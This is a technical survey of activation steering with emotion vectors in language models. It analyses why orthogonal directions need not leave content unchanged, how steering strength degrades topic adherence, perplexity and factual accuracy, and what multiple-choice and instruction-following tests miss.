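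The angle between two concept vectors doesn't determine whether adding one changes the measurement of the other. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". Adding the "happy" vector leaves the measurement of "cat" unchanged if it is orthogonal to the weights that measure "cat", whatever its angle with the "cat" vector. For example, suppose the vector for a refund is (1, 0) and the vector for warmth is (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.6, but measuring refunds with weights (1, −0.75) gives 1 for the refund vector and 0 for the warmth vector. Now suppose the two vectors are orthogonal, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the weights for measuring refunds are (1, 0.5). Adding twice the warmth vector then raises the measured refund by 1.

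Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the vectors for all features point in almost the same direction, yet a linear read-out can still recover each feature. They also prove that when every vector and every set of read-out weights has a length close to 1, the vectors for different features must be nearly orthogonal.

### Orthogonal vectors that still interact

Even if the emotion vector is exactly orthogonal to both the content direction and the weights that read that direction, the model doesn't process emotion and content separately.

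Qwen and Llama models apply RMS normalisation to the activation before each attention and neuron block and again before the final scoring. This step divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. *Angular Steering*, by Vu and Nguyen, notes that the division places every activation on a sphere of the same radius. If one component takes up more of that fixed length, the others must take up less.

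Suppose an activation consists entirely of a task component of length 1, and a developer adds an orthogonal emotion vector of length 0.5. By Pythagoras, the new length is √1.25, or about 1.118. Normalisation then shrinks the task component to 1/1.118, or about 0.894, of its former size. An emotion vector as long as the original activation would shrink it to 1/√2, or about 0.707.

The email about the broken kettle illustrates how this affects an answer. Suppose that when the model chooses between "40" and "50", "40" leads by 4 points and the whole lead comes from the task component. If we ignore all other candidates and the learned constants, the probability of "40" is 1/(1 + e^−lead).

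| Length of emotion vector relative to activation | Size of task component | Lead of "40" | Probability of "40" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.00 | 98.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 3.58 | 97.3% |
| 1 | 0.707 | 2.83 | 94.4% |
| 2 | 0.447 | 1.79 | 85.7% |

The emotion vector favours neither sum, and "40" stays ahead at any strength, so a model that always picks the top-scoring token would always offer the right sum. When the emotion vector is as long as the activation, a model that samples its tokens, as the models in EmoVec do, would offer the wrong sum in 5.6% of emails instead of 1.8%.

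Steering in the middle of the model leaves the task component of the residual stream at full size, and only the normalised copies that later layers take as input contain less of it. This reduction should fade somewhat with depth because the residual stream vector grows longer over the forward pass, as Yao and colleagues mention, while the added vector stays the same length.

The neurons inside each layer provide another meeting point. In simplified form, a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on whatever exceeds a threshold. Let x be 1 if the customer has asked for a refund and 0 if not, let y be 1 if the tone is warm and 0 if it is neutral, and consider a neuron with the output

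max(0, x + y − 1.5).

The neuron outputs 0 for a refund request in a neutral context and 0 for warmth without a refund request, but 0.5 when both are present. If its output adds to the direction for refund size, warmth makes the shop offer larger refunds, but only to customers who have asked for one. The directions for warmth and refund requests are orthogonal, so measuring the angle between them would not reveal the problem. Testing the warmth vector on questions about the weather would not reveal it either. A model could plausibly learn such a neuron from letters in which warm replies tend to go with generous settlements.

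*Parasite Features* (2026) defines two directions as independent only if moving along one does not affect the decision boundary set by the other. This neuron does not meet that definition, because warmth lowers the threshold for x from 1.5 to 0.5.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports a test on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many candidate features. Steering one concept changed it as intended but also significantly affected concepts that should have been unrelated.

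*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) splits each activation into a part that lies in a concept's subspace and a part orthogonal to it. The two parts are not statistically independent, so knowing one helps to predict the other. Replacing one while keeping the other can therefore produce combinations that would never occur naturally. Steering may do the same, and orthogonality does not show how later layers will respond to an activation unlike any that occurred in training.

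*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested steering in an experiment where the correct result was known. The error rose from 0.011 to 0.206 as the steered concept became more closely tied to the attribute that should have stayed fixed. A classifier that checked only whether the steering had reached its target gave a perfect score throughout. An emotion score would miss the same kind of error, because it also checks only the target.

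### One direction for a whole task

So far, content has meant a single direction, the size of a refund, but a task involves many. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) had three models answer questions as about 2,000 different personas and estimated that the activations varied along 15 to 23 dimensions (17 to 20 in Qwen2.5-7B). Writing a correct reply to a complaint presumably takes at least as many. Models also arrange days and months in a circle, so the deadline of 14 March may not correspond to a single direction that the warmth vector could be orthogonal to.

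Small overlaps with many directions add up. If an emotion vector has a cosine of 0.1 with each of 20 mutually orthogonal task directions, its component within the subspace they span has 0.1 × √20, or about 45%, of the vector's length. With 100 such directions the figure is 100%, so the vector would consist entirely of task content even though each cosine looks negligible. A random vector in 3,584 dimensions would have a component of only about 17% of its length in that 100-dimensional subspace.

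Averaging the task directions into one makes this worse, because overlaps of opposite sign cancel. If the warmth vector has a cosine of +0.3 with the direction for larger refunds and −0.3 with the direction for later deadlines, its cosine with their average is 0. The steered emails would still tend to offer customers refunds that are too large and deadlines that are too early.

The angle between two directions is also only a modest predictor of what a model will do. Xu and colleagues compared a persona with two others, one of which behaved much more like it, and tested whether that one was also closer to it inside the model. Cosine similarity picked the right persona 60 to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A distance measured along the curved region where the activations lie was right 66 to 68% of the time. Gao and colleagues note that steering results vary from prompt to prompt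 even when the vector is well aligned with the target concept, which they attribute to the other concepts in each text.

### From unchanged answers back to angles

Yong and colleagues made the reverse inference, that the two directions were orthogonal because the model's answers stayed correct under steering. That inference also fails because, as the £40 refund example showed, weak steering doesn't change the answer when the correct one has a wide lead, even if the directions overlap.

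The model may also have the same information in more than one place. The price of the kettle is probably in the customer's message, so later layers can read it from there even if steering has distorted the first copy. Later layers may also undo part of the change. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* documents cases in which what one layer adds points partly against what the previous layer added, mostly with cosines between −0.15 and −0.25. *Parasite Features* warns that two directions may influence each other while the model offsets the interaction in normal operation. The answers then look independent even though the directions influence each other.

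*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that steering experiments can show that a direction affects a model's output, but that it takes further evidence to show that the direction corresponds to something the model itself uses in its computation. Likewise, a flat test score shows only that steering along this direction by this amount did not change this score.

A random-direction control helps narrow down the explanation. The researcher repeats the test with random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly orthogonal to any given content direction, so these runs show the effect of adding a vector of that size with no particular relation to the task.

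| Emotion vector | Random vectors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No loss of accuracy | No loss | The push was too weak, or the test too easy, to reveal an overlap |
| No loss | Clear loss | The emotion vector spares something that the task needs |
| Loss | Similar loss | The damage comes from the size of the push |
| Loss | Little or no loss | The emotion direction itself affects the task |

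The results would favour Yong and colleagues' inference over the more mundane explanations only if the random vectors lowered accuracy and the emotion vector didn't. To test for this, a researcher has to raise the strength until the random vectors start to lower accuracy. Adding a vector of the same length along a known content direction would also help. If even that leaves the answers unchanged, the test can't detect overlap, whether because the margins are wide or because the model has a second copy of the content. Recording the probability of the correct answer, instead of only whether it came first, would reveal small shifts much sooner.

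The random vectors must be chosen carefully because activations are anisotropic. One layer's output in a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions occupies roughly 650 of them, and a vector drawn uniformly from all directions would have a component within those 650 of only about 40% of its length. Later layers may hardly respond to the part of the vector outside them, and the emotion vector would then look harmful by comparison. A fairer control takes the difference between the average activations of two random sets of texts, scales it to the right length, and repeats this with enough sets to show how much the results vary. If the intervention involves several directions at once, the control should too. For example, *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares concept subspaces in Llama-3.1-70B with random subspaces of the same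 dimension.

### What a right angle does guarantee

If the emotion vector v is orthogonal to the weights w of a linear read-out, then

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v) = w · h.

If two directions are orthogonal, adding one to any activation h, at any strength α, does not directly change the activation's dot product with the other. A later normalisation can shrink that dot product but can't change its sign. Park and colleagues proved a version of this for the final layer and tested it in LLaMA-2. Adding the vector that leads from male to female words made "queen" more likely relative to "king", but did not change the relative likelihood of "King" and "king".

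Such a guarantee holds for untried prompts too, but only for the read-outs someone has checked, and it can't cover all of them. LLaMA-2 has 32,000 output vectors in 4,096 dimensions, and the differences between them almost certainly span the whole space, so only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them. An emotion vector that has any effect at the last layer must change the relative probabilities of some words, such as "Your" and "Sorry" at the start of an email. The developer therefore has to decide which comparisons to protect, starting with the one between "40" and "50".

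## Emotion Vectors in eleven models: what happens as steering gets stronger

Yong and colleagues measured how well meaning was preserved in only one model. In an earlier paper, *Controllable Emotion Generation with Emotion Vectors*, Dong, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied one steering procedure to eleven chat models and checked whether the answers stayed on topic as steering got stronger. At the basic strength, most models stayed on topic almost as well as they did without steering, but at twice that strength all of them did considerably worse.

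### A vector for every layer

GPT-4o-mini wrote 500 queries, 100 for each of joy, anger, disgust, fear and sadness. Each model answered every query twice, once neutrally and once with the emotion, and Dong and colleagues took the difference of means, as in the example of the two customers. They computed a separate vector for each layer and, when steering, added each vector at its own layer. They did not rescale the vectors, so a strength of 1 adds the average difference unchanged.

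A strength of 1 is a bigger push than it sounds, because the residual stream carries changes forward. The emotional shift measured at layer 3 already includes whatever layers 1 and 2 contributed. Suppose the instruction to sound emotional shifts the stream by 1 unit after the first layer, 2 after the second and 3 after the third, always in the same direction. Steering then adds 1, 2 and 3 in turn, for a total of 6 by the third layer, twice the shift from the instruction. Real layers also react to what they receive and may amplify or cancel some of this, but in principle the excess grows with depth.

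For the main tests, Dong and colleagues steered with the average of the five emotion vectors, which they call the base vector. Averaging shortens the vector and keeps what the five have in common, presumably the general difference between emotional and neutral writing, with some lean towards the unpleasant because four of the five emotions are unpleasant. *Creative Collision* (2026), which mixes steering vectors for the personas of different directors, reports that two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.29 have an average of length 0.80. For five such vectors, the same geometry gives 0.66, so doubling the base vector would make it only about 1.3 times as long as a single emotion vector. The results below therefore don't show how strongly a developer can steer with joy or anger alone.

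### On topic at single strength, off it at double

The test set has 400 queries, 50 for each emotion and 150 neutral ones about daily life. Under fairly lenient instructions, GPT-4o-mini marked each answer 1 if it stayed on the question's topic and 0 if it did not. It also rated the strength of each emotion, and Dong and colleagues combined those ratings into an emotion score. Each cell in the table gives the values at zero, one and two times the base vector.

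| Model | Topic adherence | Emotion score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.9925, 0.9750, 0.5971 | 0.28, 0.86, 1.90 | 5.189, 5.408, 5.693 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.9300, 0.6125, 0.3202 | 0.23, 0.92, 1.65 | 3.772, 5.262, 2.513 |
| MiniCPM | 0.9625, 0.9500, 0.8600 | 0.40, 0.68, 1.22 | 6.974, 6.809, 8.266 |
| Vicuna | 0.9450, 0.9125, 0.8120 | 0.37, 0.52, 0.80 | 5.534, 5.838, 6.590 |
| Baichuan2 | 0.9350, 0.9200, 0.6439 | 0.40, 0.75, 1.69 | 12.18, 11.94, 8.820 |
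| Gemma | 0.6125, 0.6650, 0.4573 | 0.27, 1.20, 1.68 | 20.19, 7.534, 1.596 |

Averaged over all eleven models, topic adherence fell from 0.93 without steering to 0.88 at single strength, a drop of about 4 points, and then to 0.63 at double strength, a further drop of about 25. Among the models in the table, Qwen2.5 shows the greatest difference between the two drops. At single strength, its emotion score tripled while its topic adherence fell by 1.75 points. Doubling the vector lowered adherence by another 38 points, which a developer could not have predicted from testing single strength alone.

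The scores at double strength may be too high. Each score is an average over 400 answers marked 0 or 1, so it should be a multiple of 0.0025. Nearly all the scores at lower strengths are, but nine of the eleven at double strength are not, so some answers probably went unscored. If those were the most garbled ones, the true scores are lower.

Models also respond very differently to the same steering strength. Vicuna kept to the topic fairly well at double strength, but it also gained the least emotion of any model. A fairer comparison matches models on the emotion they expressed. At single strength, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 had nearly the same emotion score (0.86 and 0.92), yet Qwen2.5 stayed on topic in 97.5% of its answers and Llama 3.1 in 61%. MiniCPM at double strength was more emotional than either and still stayed on topic in 86%. So that much emotion need not pull a model off topic, and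 something else must explain why Llama 3.1 strayed so often. Dong and colleagues attribute it to how effectively the method extracted the vector.

The paper's tables include a run that subtracts the base vector once, a push of the same length in the opposite direction, though none that uses a random vector. Subtracting the vector left Llama 3.1's adherence at 0.8525, compared with 0.6125 when it was added, so the length of the push can't explain the whole loss. In the other models, the two runs mostly differ by only a few points. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found a similar asymmetry with persona vectors in Qwen2.5-7B, where answers became incoherent sooner when pushed towards an extreme persona than towards neutral.

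### The shop that closes at nine

An on-topic answer can still be wrong, as one printed example shows. Asked when the store closes, an unsteered model answers 9:00 PM. With the base vector added, the model writes a two-speaker script. Speaker A says they close at 9:00 PM tonight, and speaker B says "Oh, thank goodness!" and describes worrying about not making it in time.

Both answers give the same hour, but this is only weak evidence that steering would preserve a fact the model had been given. The question doesn't mention any particular store, so the unsteered model made the hour up, and the steered model repeated a likely guess.

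The second speaker is a clearer failure. The user asked a question and got a scene in which someone else asks it, or at least is relieved by the answer. If the assistant wrote the email about the broken kettle this way, it might confirm the £40 refund, give 14 March as the deadline, and then add a delighted reply from the customer. The shop could not send that email, but it would pass a check of the sum and the date. A lenient judge of topic adherence would presumably pass it too, because every line is about the refund.

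Another problem is that steering can replace a true answer to an emotional query with a false one that is still on topic. One query asks how the model felt when it first held its new puppy. Without steering, the model replies that it is a language model and has no personal experiences. With the joy vector, it says that its heart was "bursting with love". Steered towards anger and asked about a missed promotion, a model complains of having worked hard for the company for years. This may be the desired effect for a companion robot or a novelist, and Dong and colleagues have such uses in mind. But 250 of the 400 test queries are emotional, and if they resemble the printed examples, answers to them can score high on topic adherence even when steering completely reverses what they assert.

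### Why lower perplexity can mean worse text

Dong and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity. A language model reads a text and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and

perplexity = exp(average of −log p),

where p is the probability of each token that actually occurs. A perplexity of 20 means that the scoring model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Text with odd word choices scores high, so researchers often treat a low score as a sign of fluency. Here the scoring model was Llama 3.1, and it read each query together with its answer.

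Gemma's perplexity fell from 20.19 without steering to 1.596 at double strength, which suggests repetition rather than greater fluency. A perplexity of 1.596 means that Llama 3.1 gave the next token a typical probability of 63%, and ordinary prose is not that easy to guess. Suppose an answer has 20 new tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, followed by 180 tokens that repeat them and have a probability of 0.99 each because the pattern is obvious. The first 20 tokens alone have a perplexity of 10, but the whole answer has a perplexity of 1.27.

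Dong and colleagues interpret several of these falls as gains in fluency, naming Llama 3.1 and Baichuan2 at double strength as examples. Yet only 32% of Llama 3.1's answers and 64% of Baichuan2's stayed on topic at that strength. They also report that at four times the base vector, the models collapse into what they call a "repeater". It is plausible that Gemma and Llama 3.1 were already starting to collapse this way at double strength.

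Jeong observed this kind of collapse directly in another Gemma model, the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-1B. When steering strength rose tenfold, its perplexity fell from 60.5 to 19.6 and its output turned into strings such as "contentment contentment". In other small models, perplexity rose. At the higher strength it reached 1,870 in Llama-3.2 and passed 2,400 in Qwen2.5, which also mixed Chinese words into its answers. A drop in perplexity alone doesn't show that the text has collapsed, because Gemma-2-2B's perplexity also fell, by about a tenth, and its text stayed coherent.

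Counting repetition directly helps detect when steering degrades a model's text, but repetition takes several forms. *Model vs. User* (2026) steered models towards particular values and found that Qwen's repetition score rose from 0.09 to 0.74 in a condition where coherence collapsed. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes steered text that stays grammatical but recycles five-word phrases from a shrinking vocabulary. In one setting, the variety of words fell to 35% of its unsteered level, yet a detector for repeated words and very short answers flagged nothing. In another, the detector flagged 30.6% of the answers, although their vocabulary was almost as varied as without steering.

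Even a set of standard scores can miss a loss of coherence. *Steering at the Source* had GPT-4.1-mini rate the coherence of steered answers, and found that neither perplexity nor declining scores on knowledge tests predicted when coherence would fail. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses perplexity more carefully, reporting its logarithm, as computed by the unsteered model, alongside the length of the answers and the size of the change in the activations. For most of its methods, log perplexity was lowest near the best steering strength, so a low value can be a good sign when other measures agree.

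### What a first-order argument covers

The first version of *Controllable Emotion Generation with Emotion Vectors* relies only on experiments. According to the abstract of a later revision, a theoretical analysis also proves that the method maintains semantic fidelity. If fidelity includes staying on topic, the proof can't hold at every steering strength, because the experiments include counterexamples, such as doubling the vector in Llama 3.1. The proof must assume something that excludes these cases, most naturally that the steering steps are small.

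The standard tool for small steps is a Taylor expansion. Let f(h) be some smooth measure of content, such as the lead in score that "40" has over "50" when the model writes the refund. Then

f(h + αv) = f(h) + α(g · v) + ½α²(vᵀHv) + …

Here g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which f changes with each entry of h. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as h moves. A first-order argument keeps only the first two terms. Under this approximation, steering leaves f unchanged if g is orthogonal to v.

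This is the same geometric claim, with a gradient in place of a fixed content direction. The gradient depends on h, so it differs between prompts, and a steering vector at right angles to it for the kettle email may not be for an email about a lost parcel. Guaranteeing the approximation's accuracy also requires a limit on the curvature. If vᵀHv stays between −M and M along the whole path, the neglected part is at most ½Mα² in magnitude.

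Suppose "40" leads by 4 points, g · v is −0.1, vᵀHv is −2, and there are no higher-order terms. To calculate the probabilities below, we again assume that "40" and "50" are the only candidates.

| Strength α | First-order lead | Actual lead | Actual probability of "40" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 98.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.95 | 3.70 | 97.6% |
| 1 | 3.90 | 2.90 | 94.8% |
| 2 | 3.80 | −0.20 | 45.0% |

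The approximation is good enough at α = 0.5, where a test on a few hundred emails would barely detect the loss. At α = 2, it predicts that the model will strongly favor the correct sum, but the model gives the wrong one more than half the time.

Adding the second-order term doesn't always help. The neuron described earlier fires only when a refund request is combined with warmth above 0.5. At neutral tone, every derivative of its output with respect to warmth is zero, so an expansion of any order around that point wrongly predicts that warmth has no effect.

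When the vector's strength doubled, the average loss of topic adherence in the eleven models grew about sevenfold, from 4.3 points to 29.7. A loss proportional to strength would have doubled, and a purely second-order loss would have quadrupled, so the measurements look more like a sharp bend than a gentle curve. Pass-or-fail marks exaggerate such bends, because an answer can drift some way off topic before the judge fails it. Even so, extrapolating from the first step would have badly underestimated the loss at the second.

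Two features of the method further weaken a first-order argument. Because the method adds a vector at every layer, the second-order part includes a term for each pair of layers (496 in a 32-layer model) as well as one for each layer. The expansion also describes the choice of only one token, and an answer contains many. If steering gives each token a 1% chance of differing from what the model would otherwise have written, a 100-token answer has a 63% chance of differing somewhere, and from that point the model continues from a different text.

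*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) avoids the small-step assumption by analysing a simplified model in which the effect of strength on each next-token probability can be worked out. It identifies a range of strengths in which words related to the target concept are still gaining probability while unrelated words have begun to lose it. This range is useful for choosing a strength, but in an email the unrelated words that lose probability include the sum and the date.

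### Reading and comparing strength curves

A strength curve can show that steering has a usable range for a given model, vector and set of questions. Qwen2.5 at single strength is a good example, and a company could reasonably build on such a result after testing its own emails. The curve can also show where performance breaks down, though only roughly when the only settings tested are 0, 1 and 2. For the reasons given earlier, neither the flat start nor the later fall shows whether tone and content are orthogonal.

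The strength at which steering breaks down with one method can't be applied to another, because the methods measure strength differently. Yong and colleagues multiply a vector of length 1 by 5, 10 or 50 and add it at one layer. Jeong uses strengths of 0.005 and 0.05. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) steers towards sadness with a coefficient of 80 in each of the last 11 or 13 layers. In that paper, an unsteered chatbot asked whether it could do anything to make the user feel better, while one steered version complained that the user had deleted it.

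Even within one experiment, the same steering strength can disrupt a model by very different amounts. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) steers against two forms of deception, using vectors computed either from the last token of the prompt or from the tokens of the response. It then measures the steered model's perplexity, or how poorly it predicts text, on a fixed set of Wikipedia articles, so the model can't lower the score by repeating itself. At a strength of 1 against instructed fabrication, perplexity was 7.28 with the prompt vector and 48.17 with the response vector. At 1.5, it was 13.85 and 276. The response vectors were also less effective at steering. Random vectors left perplexity near its baseline. Both Yong and colleagues and Dong and colleagues compute their emotion vectors from responses.

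Stating the vector's length relative to the activations makes steering strengths easier to compare across models, but it doesn't settle how to count a vector added at 32 layers. Plotting task performance against the emotion that readers or judges find in the answers avoids this problem, because both are measured from the text. In such a comparison, answers from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 were equally emotional at single strength but differed by 36 points in how often they stayed on topic.

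## Factual accuracy, general knowledge and instruction-following under steering

Dong and colleagues' topic scores can't test Yong and colleagues' report that steering preserves facts and instruction-following. Testing that requires questions with known answers and instructions whose fulfilment researchers can check. Few studies of emotion steering use either. The closest found almost no loss of accuracy on average, but the effect varied widely between emotions.

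### Five emotions and one set of factual questions

In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) steered Llama-3.2-1B, a small chat model, towards joy, anger, sadness, surprise and disgust. They used 100 prompts from Konen and colleagues, some factual and some subjective. They also checked whether the factual answers were correct, which Konen and colleagues had not done.

They made their vectors from instructions instead of emotional texts. They put a prefix such as "Answer with joy:" before a prompt and extracted the direction associated with it. They then looked for the attention heads (the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another) whose outputs contributed most to that direction, and steered at 25 of them. At each head, the method subtracts a vector for the feature already present and adds an equally long vector for the target emotion. For example,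 if a head's output is (5, 1) and the feature already present is (2, 0), subtracting that feature and adding (0, 2) for the target emotion gives (3, 3). The method has no strength setting, only the number of heads, which they chose based on performance.

The steered model answered 89.6% of the factual questions correctly on average, compared with 90.1% when the researchers asked for the emotion in the prompt. They label the second figure "baseline", but they don't report accuracy for the model without any request for emotion. Emotional prompting may itself have lowered accuracy, in which case steering could have lowered it about as much.

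| Target emotion | Outputs showing the emotion, prompted | Outputs showing the emotion, steered | Factual accuracy, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 49.0% | 87.8% | 100% |
| Surprise | 32.7% | 79.6% | 93% |
| Sadness | 53.1% | 89.8% | 81% |
| Disgust | 75.5% | 67.3% | 78% |
| Anger | 55.1% | 24.5% | 96% |
| Average | 53.1% | 69.8% | 89.6% |

The joy row partly makes up for the missing baseline. If the questions were the same for every emotion, the model was able to answer all of them, so its errors under sadness and disgust were not due to ignorance. Stronger expression doesn't explain why sadness did worse than joy, because an emotion classifier recognised the two about equally often. Anger's 96% accuracy may just mean that the steering was weak, since only a quarter of the anger-steered outputs registered as angry, fewer than half as many as with prompting.

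Saurez and colleagues don't state how many factual questions they used, but 27 per emotion is the only number up to 50 that produces all five percentages. With 27 questions, the model missed none under joy, five under sadness and six under disgust. The 78% score under disgust would then be compatible with a true accuracy between about 59% and 89%. The difference between sadness and disgust is therefore meaningless. The gap between joy and the other two is harder to attribute to chance, though it could still shrink in a larger test.

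Some of the errors suggest how emotion can alter a factual answer. The steered model kept the first names of Alexander Graham Bell and Albert Einstein but changed their surnames, producing "Alexander Bonniweeper" and "Albert Sissoar". A model writes a name token by token, and "Bonniweeper" looks like a name that began with the right letter and then shifted towards "weep". Saurez and colleagues suggest that the representations of negative emotions may be less separate from those of words. They did not measure any angles between vectors to test this, but we would expect these errors if a sadness vector overlapped with the directions that select words, as the warmth vector overlapped with "50" in the invented scores for the kettle email.

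### Opposite pushes along the same line

Steering toward joy also did less damage than steering toward a negative emotion in a far larger model. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, steered Llama-3-70B-Instruct as it answered the prompt "Write one sentence." They trained a simple classifier to tell joy from anger in the model's activations for Reddit comments, and used the direction separating the two as the steering vector. They added this vector at the three layers where the classifier's accuracy rose most sharply. Three people who did not know each sentence's condition rated the sentences from 1 to 10 for emotional tone and coherence.

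| Target | Tone (10 = most positive) | Coherence | Words found in an English dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 7.88 | 8.68 | 100% |
| Anger | 1.07 | 2.47 | 46% |

Each row covers 20 sentences. A second version of each condition steered through neutral on the way to the target. Averaged over both versions, coherence was 8.45 for joy and 2.43 for anger. About 40% of the recognisable words in the angry sentences were expletives. Steering through neutral raised the share of recognisable words in the angry sentences from 46% to 53%, but raters did not find them more coherent.

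In the table, the anger vector is the joy vector with its sign reversed. Both have the same length, and the researchers added both at the same layers, so the experiment controls unusually well for steering strength. If a vector v is orthogonal to a content direction, so is −v. So if the joy vector had a cosine similarity of 0 with every content direction in the model, the anger vector would too. Yet the joy vector produced fluent sentences and the anger vector produced mostly garbled profanity, so orthogonality can't explain why joy was harmless here.

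The explanation must involve where each push starts and how later layers respond to where it ends. Choi and Weber propose that steering towards anger moves the activations into a region the model never encountered in training. They add that safety training may have weakened the model's representations of negative emotions, so that a step of the same length goes too far. Neither idea has much evidence yet. Choi and Weber used only one steering strength, and without unsteered sentences for comparison we can't tell whether steering towards joy reduced coherence at all. The sampling settings also strongly discouraged the model from repeating words, which may have reduced coherence further.

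In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), human readers also found text steered toward some emotions harder to follow than text steered toward others. Their comprehensibility ratings also depended on steering strength, and the effect of strength varied between emotions. Test results for a joy vector therefore may not hold for an anger vector.

### Leaving someone else's error uncorrected

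Fluent replies don't show that steering a model toward joy is harmless, because a model can write good English and still leave a false claim uncorrected, even with the correct policy in its context. Suppose the customer with the broken kettle writes, "Since you refund delivery costs, I expect £46", but the shop does not refund delivery. A good reply confirms the £40 refund and corrects the mistake.

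In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) used a test of this kind, in which the questions contain false information. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a vector for either joy or anger made it less likely to correct the errors. They had already excluded steering methods that scored below 4 out of 5 for fluency, so garbled text is unlikely to be the main reason. This is more direct evidence against behavioural separation than the misspelled surnames, because the answers are fluent and the comparison is with the same model in its default state.

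Joy may have this effect because agreeing comes more naturally to a cheerful assistant than contradicting. Anger is harder to explain this way, since we might expect an angry reply to contradict people more. Perhaps both vectors make the model focus less on checking the question and more on expressing a feeling, but the experiment did not test this.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also measured how much each steering method lowered writing quality when adding emotion. Two of their vector settings in the middle of the model show what careful tuning can achieve. The prompted model in the last row received a plain instruction to show the emotion intensely.

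| Method | Open-ended answers showing the target emotion | Fluency (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Vector at two layers, strength 3 | 50.3% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Vector at two layers, strength 5 | 74.5% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Emotional prompt | 77.5% | 4.8 | 4.6 |

The first vector setting left quality almost intact but conveyed the emotion in only half of the answers. A setting that conveyed nearly as much emotion as the prompt lowered coherence by 0.8 points, compared with 0.1 for the prompt. Other placements did far worse. Adding one vector at every layer reduced fluency to 1.6 and coherence to 1.2.

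### Flat scores on multiple-choice tests

The results that most favour behavioural separation come from tests of general knowledge. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) reports scores for seven models, before and after steering with emotion features, on four tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (grade-school science), BoolQ (reading comprehension) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). The mean score was 0.74 both times, and none of the 28 individual scores changed by more than 0.01.

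That consistency across seven models shows that interfering with emotion features doesn't necessarily damage a model's knowledge. But the study used steering to examine how models infer emotions from text, so it leaves open whether steering strongly enough to make answers sound joyful or sad would also keep the scores unchanged.

Multiple-choice tests are also easier to pass under steering than they seem, because researchers often compare the model's scores for the candidate answers and ignore every other token. A model that can hardly produce a sentence could therefore keep its full MMLU score. Suppose the correct answer, "B", has a score of 18, the best wrong letter has 15, and an expletive has 6. If an anger vector adds 14 to the expletive and nothing to the letters, the test still marks the answer correct. But if the model were writing freely, its most likely next word would be the expletive,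 which now has a score of 20.

A multiple-choice test can miss even the effect a vector was built to produce. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested one vector that made 72.7% of open-ended answers express the target emotion, with a fluency score of 4.5. When the same steered model had to pick its current emotion from a list, it chose the target only 1.7% of the time. So if steering doesn't change a model's answers to four-option chemistry questions, that is weak evidence about what the model would write in a chemistry lesson.

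The same caution applies to *SteeringSafety*, a broader benchmark of side effects. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models to refuse less, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, and measured what else changed. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 percentage points on average, while scores for social behaviour, which includes sycophancy, changed by more than 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. This may be evidence that reasoning is well separated from a model's manner, but test format may account for some of the gap, because the main reasoning tests were multiple-choice and GPT-4o judged social behaviour from free text.

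Siu and colleagues also discarded steering settings that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary requests. This filter is sensible for a developer and reduces side effects, which often more than doubled without it when they steered refusal or hallucination. The stability of reasoning therefore holds for vectors that had already passed the filter, and none of their vectors targeted an emotion.

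### Instruction-following

The kettle email has to stay under 80 words. If the neutral version has 72 words and steering adds ten words of sympathy, the email breaks the limit even though every fact in it is right. IFEval, a widely used benchmark, tests for failures like this using instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit, a word to include or a requirement to write in lower case. It would be the obvious way to test Yong and colleagues' claim about instruction-following, but no study of emotion steering appears to report IFEval results.

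*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) uses instructions from IFEval as steering targets, steering models towards valid JSON or the right length. This doesn't show how steering towards joy affects instruction-following.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 ways of steering two Gemma-2 models towards 500 general concepts, and measures eleven side effects, including effects on IFEval, MMLU and simple mathematics. On both models, any activation-steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a prompt also caused more damage overall. On the larger model, the most effective learned method raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, but worsened the eleven side-effect scores by an average of 12% of their range.

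The experiments also included a random control, which applies the difference-of-means method to texts with shuffled labels. The table shows changes in the smaller model's scores, on scales from 0 to 2, for English prompts and for the average of four other languages. Relevance means whether the answer relates to the request, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Gain in concept (English, other) | Loss of relevance (English, other) | Loss of fluency (English, other) |
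|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96, 1.03 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Difference of means | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 |
| Difference of means, shuffled labels | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.04 | 0.00, 0.04 |

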